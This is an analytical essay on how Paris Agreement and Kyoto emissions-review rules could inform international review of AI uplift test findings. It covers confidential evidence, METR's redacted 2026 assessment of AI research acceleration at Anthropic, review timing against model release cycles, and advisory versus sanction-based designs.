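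The current rules for Paris Agreement reviews, UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025), cover military as well as business secrets. Only people who need the information for the review may see it, reviewers may not keep copies, and anyone who breaches the rules during a review loses access immediately. But these rules treat access as voluntary, whereas Decision 13/CP.20 counts withheld evidence against the country. The approach in Decision 13/CP.20 would suit AI reviews better, since voluntary access would let a state withhold whatever embarrassed it.

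### Commercial, classified and dangerous material

| Reason for secrecy | Example in an inventory | Example in an AI finding | What reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Output of a country's only ammonia plant | How a developer trained its system | The data, if the reviewers have no ties to competitors |
| National security | Fuel used by the armed forces | A trial based on intelligence about real attackers | The data, on government premises and with security clearance |
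| Danger to the public | None | Tasks and answers that would help someone build a weapon | Participants' results, without the tasks |

The inventory rule on confidential data suits commercial secrets best. Classified material is harder, because an inventory review team comes from several countries, and a government is unlikely to show weapons research to an expert nominated by a rival. It could admit only reviewers from allied countries, but the rival would then have little reason to trust their report.

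The openness a state needs to prove compliance may make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They propose a data centre, verified by all the states involved, that can run calculations without exposing private data. Such a centre might recompute an uplift result from data that reviewers never see. Reviewers would still need a way to confirm that the data came from a real trial.

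Dangerous material needs more protection than the inventory rules provide. If a reviewer leaked instructions for a weapon, revoking their access would not undo the harm. But most of the team could recalculate the result and inspect the testing institution without seeing the instructions. Two or three cleared specialists could read the tasks and confirm that they matched the government's description.

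Reviewers who hold confidential data also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public AI models, and in May they tried to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In 2003 the UNFCCC secretariat proposed keeping confidential data out of desk reviews, so that experts could see it only under supervision. The Paris rules let countries send confidential data through an encrypted system. The 2003 proposal looks safer for uplift trials involving weapons.

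### METR's review of Anthropic

METR worked under similar limits when it spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It too depended on secret evidence held by the organisation it was reviewing, although it was not studying uplift. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly 140 working days, close to the 150 for an in-country inventory review.

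METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

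The public still learned something new from the private access. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Reviewers of an uplift finding could likewise catch a government's public summary that sounded firmer than its evidence.

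A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

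Byrne's argument is close to the inventory rule, under which someone still sees confidential data, though secrecy affects how. But the inventory rule gives access to trained reviewers, not politicians. A second technical team with the same access as METR would be closer to inventory review, and could test METR's interpretation of the evidence.

Anthropic also had more control over its reviewers than a country has over an inventory team. A country cannot choose the team or stop its report. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes earlier terms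 under which Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions to that review.

The inventory rules are also stricter about conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. The UNFCCC secretariat excludes any expert who acknowledges a potential conflict involving the country under review. Excluding such people would make reviewers harder to find in AI, where companies and evaluators recruit from the same small group, but rival governments probably wouldn't believe the result otherwise.

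Both systems have a weakness in how they handle confidential information. Under the Paris rules, the country alone decides what is confidential, and reviewers can't overrule it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave non-public evidence out. An AI agreement could ask reviewers to examine each withheld item and publish whether they agreed that it needed protection. The government could still keep the item secret, but it would be harder to claim confidentiality without good reason.

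### A 20-week review and a new model every few months

An inventory review report is due after 20 weeks, which is about the 4.7 months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for models' cyber tasks to double in length. New models could therefore handle tasks twice as long by the time a punctual report appeared. Over a two-year review cycle, the increase would be:

2^(24/4.7) = about 34 times

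New models also come out faster than review reports would. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. A 20-week review of GPT-5.6 Sol that began on 26 June would have ended on 13 November, seven weeks after METR published its results for Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's reviews are faster, but they can still come too late to act on. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but this judgement appeared 16 weeks after 15 July.

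Reviewers could save time by publishing a short first check within a few weeks, like the UNFCCC secretariat's status reports. The check could record whether a finding included the exact system version, a description of the comparison group, a confidence interval and an expiry date. It would warn readers about a badly reported finding while the system was still in wide use, but it would not establish whether the trial was sound.

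### Reviewing each model or the testing system

The US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If each had received a centralised review as long as an inventory's, the work would have come to:

40 × 83 = 3,320 working days

That is about four-fifths of the effort it took to review the inventories of 42 countries in a year. The real figure would be lower, because a test of one model is narrower than a national inventory. Even so, reviewers could hardly examine every finding from several countries before new models replaced the ones tested.

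Reviewers could instead review the institution that does the testing, which was the main issue in Greece's case. Decision 13/CP.20 divides the work similarly. Teams that visit a country examine its procedures and institutions, and later centralised reviews look for changes. Every report must discuss whether the arrangements are effective and reliable.

A judgement about an institution stays useful for longer than one about a model. The British government stated in a written answer of 3 December that its institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Reviewers who had examined how the institute recruits participants, keeps logs and controls access could use what they learned when they review its next finding. But the country would have to report changes as they happened, because the five years that inventory rules allow between visits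 is far too long for AI.

The drawback is that a good institution can still misjudge an important model. A minister deciding whether to allow the sale of one system needs to know about that system, not the average quality of the laboratory. Reviewers could therefore check a few randomly chosen findings during each yearly visit.

Suppose a state publishes 12 findings a year, two of them seriously flawed, and reviewers examine four. The chance that they miss both flawed findings is:

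8/12 × 7/11 = 42 per cent

The reviewers would pick at least one of the two in the other 58 per cent of cases. That protection is far from complete, but the state would not know in advance which findings they would choose, so it would have a reason to document all of them. Reviewers should examine every finding that a government uses to justify removing safeguards, because those findings are too important to leave to chance.

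### What an AI agreement could withhold

Suspension could work under Kyoto because it excluded a country from emissions trading, and a country's units were valuable only because other countries accepted them. The penalty was also closely related to the fault, and Greece could end it by repairing its inventory system.

No comparable market exists for AI findings. Harack and colleagues discuss agreements under which states would share AI chips, give one another access to AI systems or pool resources for a common goal. Each would create a benefit that members could withhold. The table adds another possible agreement, to accept one another's test results.

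| Benefit | Who would miss it | Weakness as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI chips | States that can't make or buy enough | States with their own supply lose nothing |
| Access to foreign AI systems | States without strong developers | They may be able to download other models |
| A jointly funded testing centre | States with few specialists | Suspension removes the help they need to improve |
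| Acceptance of test results abroad | States whose developers export AI systems | States that export none lose little |

Withholding chips would be an awkward penalty for poor reporting. Harack and colleagues expect the danger of misuse to be the main limit on sharing chips, so a supplier might cut off a rival for reasons unrelated to the review. The rival would then have no clear way to regain access.

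The closest match to carbon trading is countries accepting each other's test results. If reviewers found that a country's tests were unreliable, other countries would stop relying on them, and that country's developers would have to repeat the tests in each market. Acceptance could resume once the testing institution had fixed the fault. But governments would first have to build such a system, and a country with a large home market might not care much about losing its place.

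Members should not withhold warnings about dangerous AI systems. A state that did not receive such a warning might leave the system on sale, and an attack that used it could hit another country.

### Advice, sanctions and a staged design

The case for limiting reviewers to advice is strong while the science is new, because reviewers who could impose penalties might punish a state for a choice of method that later turns out to be right. An advisory review is also easier for states to join, and the Paris Agreement has attracted far more reports than Kyoto's limits did. But a state that ignored the same criticism for years would face nothing worse than embarrassment.

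Sanctions would give that state a reason to act. They might also lead states to report less, and this risk is greater for AI than for emissions. A country can't easily hide its power stations, but outsiders may never learn that a government ran an uplift trial. A government that feared a penalty could run a trial and, if it disliked the result, enter "not tested". The public would then know less than under an advisory system.

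Governments could reduce this risk by requiring testers to register trials before they begin, so that a missing result would stand out. They should also reserve penalties for missing reports and broken testing systems, and never suspend a state for reporting high uplift. A finding of high uplift might still lead to costly safeguards for the AI system, so some incentive to hide it would remain, and secret trials would still be possible.

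An agreement could start with advice and add penalties later. Emissions review developed roughly this way, from trial reviews in 2000 to the first suspension in 2008. For AI, two years of advice might give testers time to agree on methods and reviewers time to learn which faults matter. After that, other members would stop accepting results from any testing institution that had not fixed a serious fault reviewers had already reported.

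Two years is a long time in AI, though, and the advisory stage might cover the period when reliable findings matter most. Governments might also never agree to introduce penalties. They could avoid a second negotiation by putting the start date for penalties in the original agreement, but some would then refuse to join, and others could leave shortly before that date, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

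States could also be less open during the advisory stage if they expected penalties later, since an admission like Greece's in 2007 could count against them. An AI agreement could include a rule that nothing a state disclosed at that stage would count against it later, as long as it had fixed the problem by the time penalties began.

A suspended state would also need a quicker way than Greece had to prove that it had fixed the fault. The agreement could give reviewers six weeks from the state's request to inspect the testing institution, and end the suspension automatically if they missed the deadline. An underfunded review body might miss it and so readmit a state that had fixed nothing, so members would have to pay for enough reviewers before suspending any state.
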